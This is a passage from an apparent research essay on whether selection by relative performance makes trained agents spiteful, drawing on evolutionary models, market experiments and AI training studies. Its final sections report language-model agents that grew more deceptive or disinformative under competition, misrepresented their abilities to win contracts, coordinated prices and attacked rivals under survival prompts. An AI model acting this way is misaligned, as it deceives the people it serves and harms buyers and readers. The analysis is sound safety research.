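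A large population also gives no protection against harm that doesn't lower the payoff of whoever inflicts it. Neill describes a game in which two residents earn 2 each. A mutant that meets a resident also earns 2, but leaves the resident with 0, and two mutants that meet earn −1 each. A single mutant averages 2 and the residents average slightly less, whatever the size of the population. Mutants become more common until there are three, when their losses against each other cancel the advantage. The infinite-population theory wrongly predicts that they die out. The secret 100-point penalty in Oesterheld's imagined tournament is another example of this kind of harm.

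### Selfish or spiteful?

In 1977 the biologist Jared Verner suggested that animals might hold "super-territories", larger than they need, to keep others away from food or nesting sites. This would be indiscriminate spite, because the owner excludes others regardless of relatedness. Stephen Rothstein objected that such a trait would spread very slowly in all but the smallest populations and would be unstable even if it spread. Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, showed that it could be stable, but that there would be little spite in a large population.

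Rory Smead and Patrick Forber later revived the idea with models of finite populations. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* analyses their model of 2014, in which individuals meet in pairs and are either prosocial or spiteful. A prosocial individual gives its partner a payoff of b. A spiteful one pays a cost a to withhold this, which leaves its partner with a baseline of 1 (less the partner's own cost, if it is spiteful too). Selection favours spite if

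b > a(N − 1) + 1.

Withholding the benefit deprives the partner of b − 1, so selection again favours spite when the harm is more than N − 1 times the cost. With a cost of 0.1, this requires b to exceed 10.9 in a population of 100 and 3.4 in a population of 25. The condition does not depend on how many individuals are already spiteful, so once selection favours spite, it does so until nobody is prosocial. If b is 12, each individual's payoff in a population of 100 falls from 12 to 0.9. The paradox in the title is that the more valuable cooperation is, the more an individual can gain relative to its rivals by withholding it.

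Chance contributes to this result because, when b is large, losing 0.1 makes little proportional difference to fitness, and spite can take over by luck. Forber and Smead tested this by changing the formula so that individuals could, in effect, meet themselves, which removes the advantage of spite in finite populations. Spite then took over less often, but its chance of taking over still approached one half as b rose, so the spread of spite in a simulation does not by itself show that selection favoured it.

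*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* also shows how spite can limit its own spread. If two spiteful individuals each lose an extra point whenever they meet, each new spiteful individual lowers the payoffs of the others. With b at 26 and a population of 100, selection would favour spite only until about 16 individuals were spiteful.

Patel and colleagues accept that indiscriminate harm can evolve in small populations but deny that it is spite. They measure fitness by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood and assume a constant population size, so every place one individual loses goes to another. Suppose that in a population of 5, an actor gives up 1 place in the next generation to destroy 9 of a rival's. If all five compete equally for the 10 vacant places, each gets 2. The actor ends up with 1 more surviving offspring, the rival with 7 fewer, and each of the three bystanders with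 2 more. Because the actor gains, the behaviour is selfish.

Hamilton's calculation includes the actor in the reference population, so the term (−1/(N − 1))B, which measures the actor's own gain from reduced competition, looks like a benefit that reaches its genes through others. To avoid this, Patel and colleagues put the actor, its victims and the bystanders in separate groups, and measure the actor's relatedness to the victims relative to the bystanders. An actor that harms at random is equally related to both, so R is zero, and selection can favour the harm only if the actor gains directly. Spite in the strict sense requires kin discrimination, or harm directed at less related individuals so that closer relatives benefit.

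They repeated the analysis of super-territories and found the same stable size as before, 1/(aN), where a is the rate at which extra territory reduces the owner's fertility. Their analysis changed only how the behavior is classified. They acknowledge a rival view that biologists should classify harm by its immediate effects, which would still make a super-territory spiteful. The dispute is therefore largely about definitions, and both sides expect more harm in smaller populations.

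The definitions matter for trained agents because an agent's payoff is not the same as its fitness. In the two-firm market, a firm that raises its output from 4 to 6 shows payoff spite. But if the trainer keeps whichever firm earns more, the move makes the firm more likely to survive. In Patel and colleagues' terms, the move is then selfish, because it raises the firm's fitness even though it lowers its payoff.

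This removes one reason to doubt the prediction. Strict biological spite needs negative relatedness, but payoff spite in training does not, and agents would not have to tell relatives from strangers. However, selection would stop favouring harm to rivals if that harm no longer improved the agent's own fitness. The prediction is also only about behaviour, and an agent that harms rivals just to survive does not have a spiteful preference.

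### The scale of competition

All of these formulas depend on N, which can be smaller than the whole population. Animals often compete mainly with their neighbours, so an individual's success depends on how it compares with them. *Sperm Sociality*, a review of cooperation and conflict among sperm, makes this point. Andy Gardner and Stuart West applied the idea to spite in 2004 under the name "scale of competition".

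Suppose that animals live in groups of n within a very large population. Let a now stand for the fraction of competition that takes place within the group, with the rest spread over the whole population. An actor pays c to take b from one member of its group. The group's average falls by (b + c)/n, so the standard that the actor has to beat falls by a(b + c)/n. This is more than the actor's own cost if

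b/c > n/a − 1.

If all competition is local, a is 1 and the harm must be more than n − 1 times the cost, as in an isolated population of n. In a group of 5 with half its competition local, the harm must be more than 9 times the cost, as in a population of 10. If all competition is global, a is zero and no amount of harm is enough for selection to favour spite. Selection can therefore favour as much harm in a species with millions of members as in a population of 5, if those members compete for survival in separate groups of 5.

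Larger games favor spite because an actor can harm more individuals, while a larger pool of competitors weakens it by diluting the actor's gain from that harm. Models that include both effects go back at least to Schaffer. The dilution disappears if selection compares only the two players of each game, as in a 2003 model by Morgan and Steiglitz that *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes.

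Patel and colleagues point out that indiscriminate harm resembles a public good, because everyone who escapes it benefits from the reduced competition. In the example of five animals, each bystander gained twice as much as the actor without giving anything up. The smaller the group, the larger the share of this benefit that returns to the actor. Indiscriminate help in a small group instead strengthens the individuals the helper competes with.

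### Bacteria and fig wasps

Many bacteria make bacteriocins, toxins that kill competing bacteria. Producing them uses energy, and some cells die in the process. Bacteria that carry the gene for a toxin usually also carry a gene for immunity to it, so the toxin spares their relatives and kills others. This discriminating harm satisfies even the strict definition of spite.

Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012), in *Spite Versus Cheats*, tested when spite is advantageous. They took a strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that makes the toxin pyocin S2, and a mutant of it that lacks the toxin gene, and grew each separately in flasks with a third strain that the toxin kills. They tested the toxin-producer and the mutant at seven starting proportions, from 0.1% to 99.9% of the mixture, with six replicates of each. After 96 hours they counted colonies to compare how fast the strains had grown.

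The toxin producers had their greatest advantage at intermediate starting frequencies, a statistically clear pattern (P < 0.001 for the quadratic term). When producers are rare, most of the food that their toxin frees goes to others. When they are very common, few competitors are left to harm, and the toxin's benefit barely outweighs the burden of making it. The mutant without the toxin showed no such peak. It did slightly worse when it was common, which the researchers' model had not predicted, and they suggest that the two competing strains may have used slightly different resources.

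The advantage also depended on the victims. Toxin producers did best at higher frequencies against "cheats", bacteria that used an iron-gathering molecule produced by others but made much less of it themselves. Earlier work that Inglis and colleagues cite found that infections harmed the host least when toxin producers were at intermediate frequencies. A strain can thus gain from killing its rivals while the bacteria as a whole grow more slowly.

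The experiment is good evidence that organisms evolve to harm others at their own expense when competition is local. It does not test the effect of population size, since each flask began with about 10,000 cells and all the flasks had roughly the same degree of local competition. It also does not test indiscriminate harm, because the producers were immune to their own toxin.

Fig wasps match the theory of small groups more closely. In some species the males fight, often to the death, over females inside a single fig. Patel and colleagues cite field studies that found much more intense fighting when there were fewer males in a fig. This is to be expected if males fight harder when they have more to gain. A male that kills his only rival goes from half the matings to all of them. If there are 20 males and he kills one, his expected share rises only from 5% to 5.3%, and the 18 other survivors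 gain as much as he does.

Biologists have cited these wasps as a possible case of spite, but Patel and colleagues consider their behavior extreme selfishness, unless the males turn out to spare their relatives. The selfish interpretation is more relevant to the prediction about training because it requires only a few competitors and a direct gain from removing one of them.

Hamilton noted that such examples are scarce in nature partly because very small populations tend to die out before anyone can observe them. A developer who keeps a population at a fixed size prevents it from dying out.

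### Recent models of population size

Newer work has found that spite can also evolve in large populations. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, model organisms that alter their surroundings in ways that outlast them, for example by releasing a toxin. One simulation had 8,450 adults, with 50 in each of 169 patches. By the formula for contemporaries, the weight on another individual's payoff would be only −1/8,449. The population still evolved to release a costly toxin that harmed only later generations, after those that released it had died.

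The toxin travelled much further than the organisms' offspring. It therefore fell mostly on places where the actor's descendants were less likely to live than chance would predict, and selection puts a negative weight on payoffs in such places. The actor was already dead and could not benefit directly, so this was spite in the strict sense. Mullon and colleagues call it indiscriminate because no individual recognises or chooses its victims. It nevertheless seems compatible with Patel and colleagues' claim that spite requires kin discrimination, because the harm falls on less related individuals. Distance determines who is harmed, as recognition does in other models. When the toxin and the offspring travelled similar distances, selection tended to favour helping instead.

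Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, found that spite increased with population size. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Players could offer or demand either 10% or 50%, and a player counted as spiteful if it offered 10% but demanded 50%. Refusing a 10% offer costs the responder 0.1 of the sum and the proposer 0.9, so the weight −1/(N − 1) on the proposer's payoff would by itself favour refusal only in populations smaller than 10.

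Patra and colleagues' model adds prejudice. Prejudiced players make better offers to each other and accept lower offers from each other, but treat unprejudiced players worse. In simulated populations of 10, 20 and 100 players, spite became rarer as the population grew when the adjustment for prejudice was below half the gap between the high and low offers. Above that threshold, spite became more common as the population grew. With 100 players and strong selection, about half of the population was spiteful, compared with the quarter expected from random change.

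Patra and colleagues attribute the trend to mutation and chance, which have more influence in small populations and stop any one strategy from dominating. Their short-term fitness formula also counts a player's own strategy among those it meets, which removes the advantage that spite gets from a small population. A long-term version of the model, which does not count the player's own strategy, gave the same ordering at moderate strengths of selection. In both versions, the trend depended on prejudice. Spite did not rise sharply when players treated outsiders worse without also favouring their own kind.

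*Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) links spite in the same game to the resources players divide, and argues that this feedback can promote fairness.

These models are consistent with Schaffer's result, which concerns a single mutant that harms the players it meets regardless of who they are. In them, spite can also arise through recognition or geography, and a larger population does not prevent this. Increasing N protects only against harm that benefits the player causing it by lowering the average payoff of a small group of competitors.

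## Selection by pairwise comparison

A large population reduces the advantage of harming an opponent only when selection compares each agent with an average. Suppose instead that two agents out of a million play a game, and the one that earns less copies the other. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 2 finishes ahead, so the opponent copies it. The other 999,998 agents don't affect the comparison.

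*Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models selection by pairwise comparison. In this model, behavior that harms both the actor and others can spread through an infinite population, even if individuals treat relatives and strangers alike.

### The spiteful replicator equation

The replicator equation is the standard description of how strategies spread in an infinite population. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that plays strategy i, and let aᵢⱼ be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. Strategy i's average payoff against the whole population is πᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼaᵢⱼ, and the average payoff of everyone in the population is π̄. The share of strategy i changes at the rate

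dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

so a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average.

Morgan and Steiglitz derive this equation from imitation. Individuals meet at random in pairs, and the less fit of the two switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in their fitness. If fitness is a strategy's average payoff against the population, the result is the ordinary equation. If fitness is the payoff from the game that the two have just played against each other, the result is

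dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ),

which they call the spiteful replicator dynamic.

To cover the cases in between, they give an individual with strategy i that meets strategy j a fitness of

(1 − α)πᵢ + αaᵢⱼ,

where α runs from 0 (only the average counts) to 1 (only this game counts). The population then follows the ordinary replicator equation for a different game, in which aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ replaces each payoff aᵢⱼ. It evolves as if every player put a weight of λ = −α on its opponent's payoff, and at α = 1 this is the full relative objective. In a constant-sum game the change has no effect on which strategies do best, for the reason given earlier for λ.

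*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* describes a model by C. Hilbe that connects this result to group size. The population is again infinite, but individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of n. The effective payoff is aᵢⱼ − (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)/n, which is proportional to aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ/(n − 1). The weight on the other player's payoff is therefore −1/(n − 1), the same as found earlier for fully local competition, and it equals −1 in groups of two.

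### Hawks and Doves

Morgan and Steiglitz illustrate their equation with the hawk–dove game. Two animals want a resource worth V = 0.4, and a fight between two Hawks costs C = 0.6. The payoffs below are for the animal named on the left.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Dove | 0 | 0.2 |

Under the ordinary equation, Hawks settle at V/C, or two-thirds of the population, where both strategies earn the same. Under the modified equation their share is

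(V/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α),

until it reaches 1 at α = (C − V)/(C + V), which is 0.2 in this game.

Morgan and Steiglitz checked these predictions by simulating 1,000 individuals over 25,000 contests, starting with between 100 and 900 Hawks. The number of Hawks converged to the predicted value from every starting point. The table adds the average payoffs that follow from the game.

| α | Hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff | Population average |
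|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | −0.007 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 | none left | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 | none left | −0.1 |

At α = 0.1, Hawks make up more than four-fifths of the population, although Doves earn more on average. At α = 0.2, Hawks replace the last Doves, even though each Hawk earns −0.1 and a lone Dove among Hawks would earn 0. Population size alone cannot explain this, because with 1,000 individuals the weight of −1/999 from Schaffer's formula would raise the number of Hawks only from 667 to 668.

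The threshold of 0.2 comes from the case where nearly every animal plays Hawk. An animal that plays Hawk instead of Dove against a Hawk loses 0.1, and its opponent loses 0.5, because the opponent would have earned 0.4 and now earns −0.1. This is payoff spite, and it is favored under the modified equation when 0.5α is at least 0.1.

At α = 1, losses from fighting drop out of the equation. Two Hawks that fight each lose 0.1, but because their losses are equal, neither has a reason to switch. Two Doves also tie. The population changes only when a Hawk meets a Dove, and the Hawk always wins by 0.4 to 0. Hawks therefore take over, and the average payoff falls from 0.2 in an all-Dove population to −0.1 in an all-Hawk one.

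### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, found a similar effect in markets. Each firm copies the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous round, and occasionally tries a random output instead. In the long run the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, as it would under perfect competition (the Walrasian outcome).

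All firms in this market have the same costs and sell at the same price. When the price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. The others copy its output and the price falls. When the price is below cost, the firm that sells the least loses the least, so copying pushes the price back up. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to a wider class of games, including ones in which players draw on a common resource or spend money to compete for a prize.

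Computer models of learning firms have produced the same outcome, but not always. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, compared two versions of a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly selects and varies strategies. Firms that learned from one another reached the competitive output, while firms that each chose among their own strategies, by their own profits, reached the lower output of the Nash equilibrium. Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, questioned the result for individual learning, because Arifovic had earlier found that both kinds of learning led to the competitive output. The result for social learning is also disputed. *Robust Evolutionary Algorithm Design for Socio-Economic Simulation* reports that firms that learn from one another can overcome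 the spite effect and earn high profits if the algorithm has suitable settings.

### Whom people copy

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, tested whether people who copy their direct rivals compete harder than people who copy others. Their 162 subjects played 60 rounds of a market game in groups of three. The price was 120 minus total output, production was free, and each player chose among five outputs between 20 and 40. The players did not know these rules and saw the five choices only as letters. They earned money in proportion to their own points, so beating a rival brought no reward in itself.

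Each player kept one of three roles throughout, but the groups changed at random every round. The researchers varied what players saw after each round:

- the choices and profits of the two rivals in their own group
- the choices and profits of the two players with the same role in other groups
- both of these, plus the average profit of all nine players in their population.

Suppose all nine players in a population produce 30, the Nash equilibrium, and earn 900 each. One then switches to 36. The price in that group falls from 30 to 24, so that player earns 864 and the two rivals earn 720 each. The rivals can see that 36 earned more than 30 in their group, so they will switch to it if they copy success. But players with the same role in other groups can see that 36 earned 864 while their own 30 earned 900, so they have no reason to switch.

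Apesteguia and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of copying rules, players who see only their own group end up producing 40 each and earning nothing. Players who see only their own role end up producing 30 each. They also simulated players who 80% of the time copied the best choice they saw and otherwise chose at random. The table compares average profits in the last 30 rounds.

| What players saw | Simulated profit | Profit of human players |
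|---|---|---|
| Rivals in their own group | 204.9 | 604.6 |
| Both | 591.1 | 691.1 |
| Same role in other groups | 855.3 | 804.6 |

Profits did not differ significantly in the first round. By the second half of the game they were in the predicted order, and the differences between neighbouring rows were significant (p = 0.037 and p = 0.006). The effect was much smaller than in the simulation, because many players did not simply copy. About 58% of choices fitted the rule that players copy the best choice or keep their own, compared with 35% expected by chance. About a tenth of the players followed the rule more than 80% of the time.

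Copying is probably not the only cause of the difference, because people who could see their rivals' profits may also have wanted to beat them, which would also raise output. Even so, the experiment shows that a group paid for absolute points can move towards the relative outcome if its members judge their choices against direct rivals.

Vega-Redondo's proof assumes that all firms have the same costs, which is true of few real populations. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) proves that even a tiny difference in fixed costs can undermine the result if firms can adjust their output in small enough steps. A firm with lower fixed costs can cut its output slightly and still earn the most, so the others copy the cut even though it did not cause the firm's success. In theory, the market can then spend time at any output that all the firms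 share.

They tested this with 45 people in 15 groups of three, who saw their rivals' choices and profits. In eight of the groups, one player secretly received 50 extra points per round. This inequality should have weakened the push towards competition, but average profits, excluding the bonus, were 42% below the Nash level in those groups and 40% below it in the others, which was not a significant difference.

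These experiments lasted only 60 rounds. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) report in *From Imitation to Collusion* that people with little information moved from imitation to collusion in the long run. A training process that only copies and varies agents might not make the same transition, because collusion requires more than copying whoever earned the most.

### Head-to-head results and average scores

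A developer can use α to describe a selection rule. In Morgan and Steiglitz's formula, α is the weight on the game that the two agents being compared played against each other. If selection compares their average scores over many games, α is the share of those games in which they played each other.

If two agents play each other and the loser copies the winner, all the games that count are between them, so α is 1. Now suppose 30 agents each play all the others once, and one then copies another with a higher average score. Each of these two played one of its 29 games against the other, so α is 1/29, the same weight that Schaffer's formula gives for a population of 30. If the two agents never meet, and neither affects the other's opponents, α is 0.

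Playing more games weakens an agent's incentive to harm its opponent only if the games add opponents. Two agents that play only each other still have an α of 1 after 100 games. Averaging those games gives a more reliable measure of which agent does better, but leaves the incentive unchanged. The Capture the Flag agents copied one another in pairs, but their Elo ratings came from matches against many opponents. Wins and losses in Capture the Flag are also constant-sum, so α would make no difference.

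*α-Rank* (2019), a method for evaluating AI agents, uses pairwise comparison directly. It ranks agents by simulating how they would spread through a population, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) still uses it. For symmetric two-player games, the method draws two individuals from one population and has them play each other. One may then copy the other, with a probability that depends on the difference between their payoffs in that game. The α in the name is the strength of selection. In Morgan and Steiglitz's terms, the weight on the pair's own game is 1.

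The method ranks strategies by how much time the simulated population spends playing each one. In the game above, its formula gives a population that spends about 88% of its time in the Hawk state, with 50 individuals and a selection strength of 0.1, as in the examples in *α-Rank*. A developer who kept the top-ranked agent would keep the Hawk, although a population of Hawks earns less than a population of Doves.

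For games with several roles, the method instead uses a separate population for each role. As in Oesterheld's two pools, individuals compete only with members of their own population, whom they never play, so harming an opponent brings no advantage. If one population of Hawks and Doves plays another, strong selection leads one to play Hawk and the other Dove, so the fights that dominate the one-population version become rare.

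### Whether α is small in practice

Morgan and Steiglitz expected α to be small in nature, because an animal's success depends on the whole population as well as on individual contests. When α is small, the share of Hawks is approximately (V/C)(1 + 2α), so the increase over V/C is roughly proportional to α. On this view, selection in nature is mostly a comparison with the average, and pairwise comparison adds only a little harm.

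This is a reasonable guess about animals, but in training α depends on how the developer schedules and compares agents. Letting the loser of each match copy the winner sets α to 1, while averaging over many opponents would keep it small.

A small α can also matter when agents can harm others at little loss to themselves. In the Hawk–Dove example, an α of only 0.02 raises the share of Hawks from 66.7% to 69.4% and lowers the population's average payoff by a sixth. If the loss from a fight were 0.42 instead of 0.6, Hawks would take over completely at an α of about 0.024, but if it were 4, they would do so only at about 0.82.

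The market experiment also gives some evidence about mixed comparisons. Players who saw both groups could compare themselves with two direct rivals and with two players in the same role elsewhere. They earned 113.5 points less than players who saw only their own role, more than half of the 200-point gap between the two pure treatments.

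## Whether training on relative performance makes agents spiteful

The models of Schaffer and of Morgan and Steiglitz predict which behaviour selection favours, but not what an agent wants. The conclusion that relative selection will make AI systems spiteful rests on four claims: the training scheme rewards agents for harming others, the agents learn to do it, they come to want the harm for its own sake, and they still want it in settings unlike their training. Each claim depends on the previous one and has less evidence to support it.

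### Which training schemes reward harm

A training scheme rewards harm if it compares agents with those they play and if they can lower one another's scores. Capture the Flag meets both conditions, because agents compete for places in the population with opponents they can tag. But matches in both Capture the Flag and StarCraft are constant-sum, so an agent judged only by its own wins has as much reason to harm an opponent as one judged by rank. Relative selection therefore adds no incentive for harm within either game. Capture the Flag teammates also belong to the same population, but an agent cannot get ahead by sabotaging a teammate because they share every win and loss.

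A better test is a game in which all the players can do well or badly together. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained a population of 50 agents in two such games. Five players at a time collect apples worth 1 point each. A player can also tag another, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the tagged player loses 50. An agent's fitness was a moving average of its own points.

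Scoring each agent on its own points sounds like an absolute objective, but population-based training still compares agents' points to decide which of them to copy. A tag takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the agent it tags. In a population of 50, this lowers the average of the other 49 agents by 50/49, or about 1.02 points, so the tagger gains about 0.02 points relative to that average. In Schaffer's terms, harming another agent gives an advantage in a population of this size only if the harm is more than 49 times the attacker's own loss. Here it is 50 times, so one more agent in the population would cancel the advantage.

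The same tag is worth much more if selection compares the tagger with fewer agents.

| Standard for comparison | Effect of one tag on the standard | Tagger's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed target | 0 | −1 |
| Average of the other 49 agents | −1.02 | +0.02 |
| Average of the other 4 players in the game | −12.5 | +11.5 |
| The tagged player alone | −50 | +49 |

Wang and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from the rules of the game. They describe the copying rule only as standard population-based training, so the calculation assumes that each agent is compared with the average. If each agent is instead compared with one other chosen at random, the average gain is still 0.02, because the chance of choosing the tagged player is only 1 in 49.

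An advantage of 0.02 points per tag is tiny. In Harvest, one of the two games, groups of five agents with no evolved social motives collected about 400 points per episode, or 80 per agent. To get 1 point further ahead of the population average, an agent would have to make about 50 tags in an episode and give up 50 points. Ordinary luck would probably change its score by more than 1 point.

### Whether agents learn to harm

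Even if selection favours a behaviour, gradient learning may discourage it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the inner loop trained each agent on its own points plus, in some versions, a social reward that evolved during training. Without the social reward, tagging lowers an agent's training reward by 1 and brings no immediate benefit, so gradient steps teach agents not to tag. Gradient learning also updates agents far more often than evolution does. Evolution could change agents only after a burn-in period of 4 million steps (4,000 episodes), while gradient steps continued throughout.

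The outer loop could still spread tagging by copying agents that happened to do it, or by evolving a social reward that favored other players' losses. Wang and colleagues found more tagging in Harvest when each agent's social reward evolved according to that agent's own points than when five players shared a reward that evolved according to their total. One would expect this difference if competition between individuals encourages harm. But the experiment compared individual with group selection and did not test absolute selection. Tagging was also more common when the social reward used players' expected future points instead of their past ones, so the selection rule was probably not the only influence. In Cleanup, the other game, agents tagged much less overall, although a tag had the same effect on both players' points.

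Counting tags cannot show whether agents were spiteful, because tagging can also benefit the tagger. Apples in Harvest grow back more slowly when few other apples remain nearby, so each player benefits if the others pick less. If players learn to stay away from an agent that tags them, the tagger may later collect enough extra apples to make up for the point it lost by tagging. Wang and colleagues included tagging partly so that agents could punish free-riders.

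Gradient learning would encourage tagging if the comparison were part of the training reward. If a developer subtracted the average reward of the other four players in Harvest, as OpenAI Five's developers did with the enemy team, one tag would raise the tagger's training reward by 11.5 instead of lowering it by 1. An apple would add only 1, so agents would have a strong reason to tag whenever they had a target. Agents are therefore more likely to learn to harm others when developers put a relative objective in the training reward than when they use it only as fitness.

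Capture the Flag shows that agents readily learn to act against opponents when this helps them win. Jaderberg and colleagues measured a tagging accuracy of 80% for their agents and 48% for people. To test how much accuracy mattered, they discarded some of the agents' successful tags in matches against scripted opponents. The agents won about 90% of matches at 40% accuracy and nearly all at 80%. Tagging also makes a flag carrier drop the flag, so an agent whose only objective was winning would learn to tag too.

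### From behaviour to preference

Macé and colleagues suggest that a spiteful preference could arise as a "direct proxy" for high fitness. An agent that wanted its rivals to do badly would often do what relative selection rewards, without having to work out how each harmful act affects its rank. Rivals would not need to know about the preference or respond to it, whereas spite as a commitment works by changing how others treat the agent.

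Many other preferences would produce the same behaviour in training. An agent might want to finish first and harm rivals only when that helps it win. Or it might want whatever training rewards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a family of such motives, including a desire for high reward in the current episode and a desire to be deployed. Like spite, these motives are plausible results of training because they are simple and fit a wide range of training tasks. A fitness-seeking agent might betray another copy of itself for a reward, but it would take no satisfaction in the other's loss.

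In constant-sum games, every weight λ below 1 ranks the outcomes identically, so a perfect Go player would play the same moves whether it was spiteful, indifferent to its opponent or even fairly altruistic. Training on such games does not directly select among these weights, so what the agent wants must depend on something else, such as which goals its network learns most easily. Macé and colleagues worry that training on many zero-sum games could favour general spite, because reducing the other player's reward is always a good strategy in those games.

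In a general-sum game such as the two-firm market, relative scoring would remove a firm that cares only about its own profit and keep one that wants to beat its rival. But it would also keep a firm that wants only to finish ahead and is indifferent to its rival's losses once the contest is over.

One could tell these agents apart by testing them where harming another player gains them neither points nor rank. Suppose the final ranking is already fixed, the players will never meet again, and an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 from another. An agent that pursues only points or a high rank should decline, while one that places enough value on the other's loss should accept. The test would also have to rule out habit, because an agent might harm others as it did before without detecting that the situation had changed.

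The evolved rewards in Capture the Flag are the closest thing to direct evidence on how selection changes agents' motives. The weight on tagging an opponent doubled over training, but Jaderberg and colleagues had fixed the sign of every weight themselves. They made tagging an opponent a reward, and made being tagged and any opposing success with the flag penalties. They drew the initial size of each weight at random, between 0.1 and 10. Mutation only rescaled the weights, so it could double one with four 20% increases in a row but could never turn a penalty into a reward.

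Selection for winning thus strengthened a motive that the developers had supplied. The original Quake III scoring also gives players a point for tagging an opponent, or two if the opponent is carrying the flag. An experiment would be more informative if it started the weight on harming opponents at zero and let mutation move it either way. Even then, the internal reward is only the number used to train the agent, so it would not show why the agent tags opponents. The agent may do so because it expects tagging to help it win, out of habit, or because it wants the opponent to fail.

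Wang and colleagues' reward networks could have provided better evidence. These small networks computed an agent's social reward from each player's recent or expected points, so evolution could in principle have produced networks that penalized an agent for other players' gains. If the networks selected for individual success did this, it would be a good sign of evolved spite, at least in the training reward. But Wang and colleagues published the final weights only for networks that were shared within a group and selected for group success. In Cleanup, they interpret those weights as making other players' rewards rewarding in themselves.

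For a change in training reward to make an agent spiteful, it also has to give the agent a lasting goal. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. If early training strongly influences the result, an agent may first acquire rough motives that earn reward, some of which later become a stable goal. To prevent spite, developers would then have to predict both which motives a training scheme produces and what those motives turn into. If early training matters little, the result depends mainly on the loss function and on which goals networks learn most easily. An agent trained to beat others could then be spiteful if it adopted that objective as its own.

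They offer no experiment that would decide between these possibilities, but they say some findings would count against their concern, such as evidence that networks trained in games of mixed cooperation and conflict do not learn motives that depend on whether others get what they want. Jaderberg and colleagues could predict many facts about the game from their agents' internal activity, including whether a teammate was holding the flag. But an agent can know where the flag is without representing what an opponent wants, so these results leave the question open.

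Selection can also change behaviour when agents have no information about what it favours. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the researchers never told language-model agents the payment rule or gave them feedback, but in one version of the market the agents still shifted towards shorter, less accurate output. The researchers note that this looks like an attempt to exploit a reward, although the agents had no stated reward. A population can become more harmful in the same way, without any member aiming to cause harm.

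### Language models trained or told to compete

Experiments with language models give clearer evidence that competition can increase harmful behaviour, but the harm is mostly to people other than the competitors. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

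El and Zou used another language model to look for harmful content before and after training, and checked its accuracy with human evaluators. The table gives the text feedback results as the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
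| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but from a low starting point, while Llama's fell. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

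Harmful content sometimes increased with almost no gain in competitive success. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, while its win rate against the original model rose by only 0.08 percentage points. Training on the preferred messages may have changed the model's style in ways that had little to do with why readers preferred them.

These results concern deception for gain. A false claim about a product misleads the customer, and the competing message loses only because the customer prefers the one with the false claim. In training, the same model wrote both messages separately and had no way to sabotage the competing one. El and Zou did not train a control model on readers' ratings of single messages. If readers like exaggeration, such ratings could reward it just as much, so the experiment cannot show that comparing messages caused the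 harm.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes similar deception in a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026). Agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. A winning lie deprives a rival of the contract, but it need not be spiteful, because the agent has an ordinary reason to want the contract. The paper also cites an experiment by Tian (2026) in which competing sellers used guidance from another language model to coordinate their prices. Such coordination can harm buyers, but it is the opposite of spite between sellers.

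Prompts alone can make language models treat rivals more aggressively. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models that they were in a zero-sum discussion with only one winner, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model scored their answers for over-competition, the paper's term for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks. The table compares these scores with those from an ordinary debate. The "fair judge" is an additional model that comments on each answer's quality after every round.

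| Task | Ordinary debate, 4 agents | Survival prompt, 4 agents | Survival prompt and fair judge, 4 agents | Survival prompt, 10 agents |
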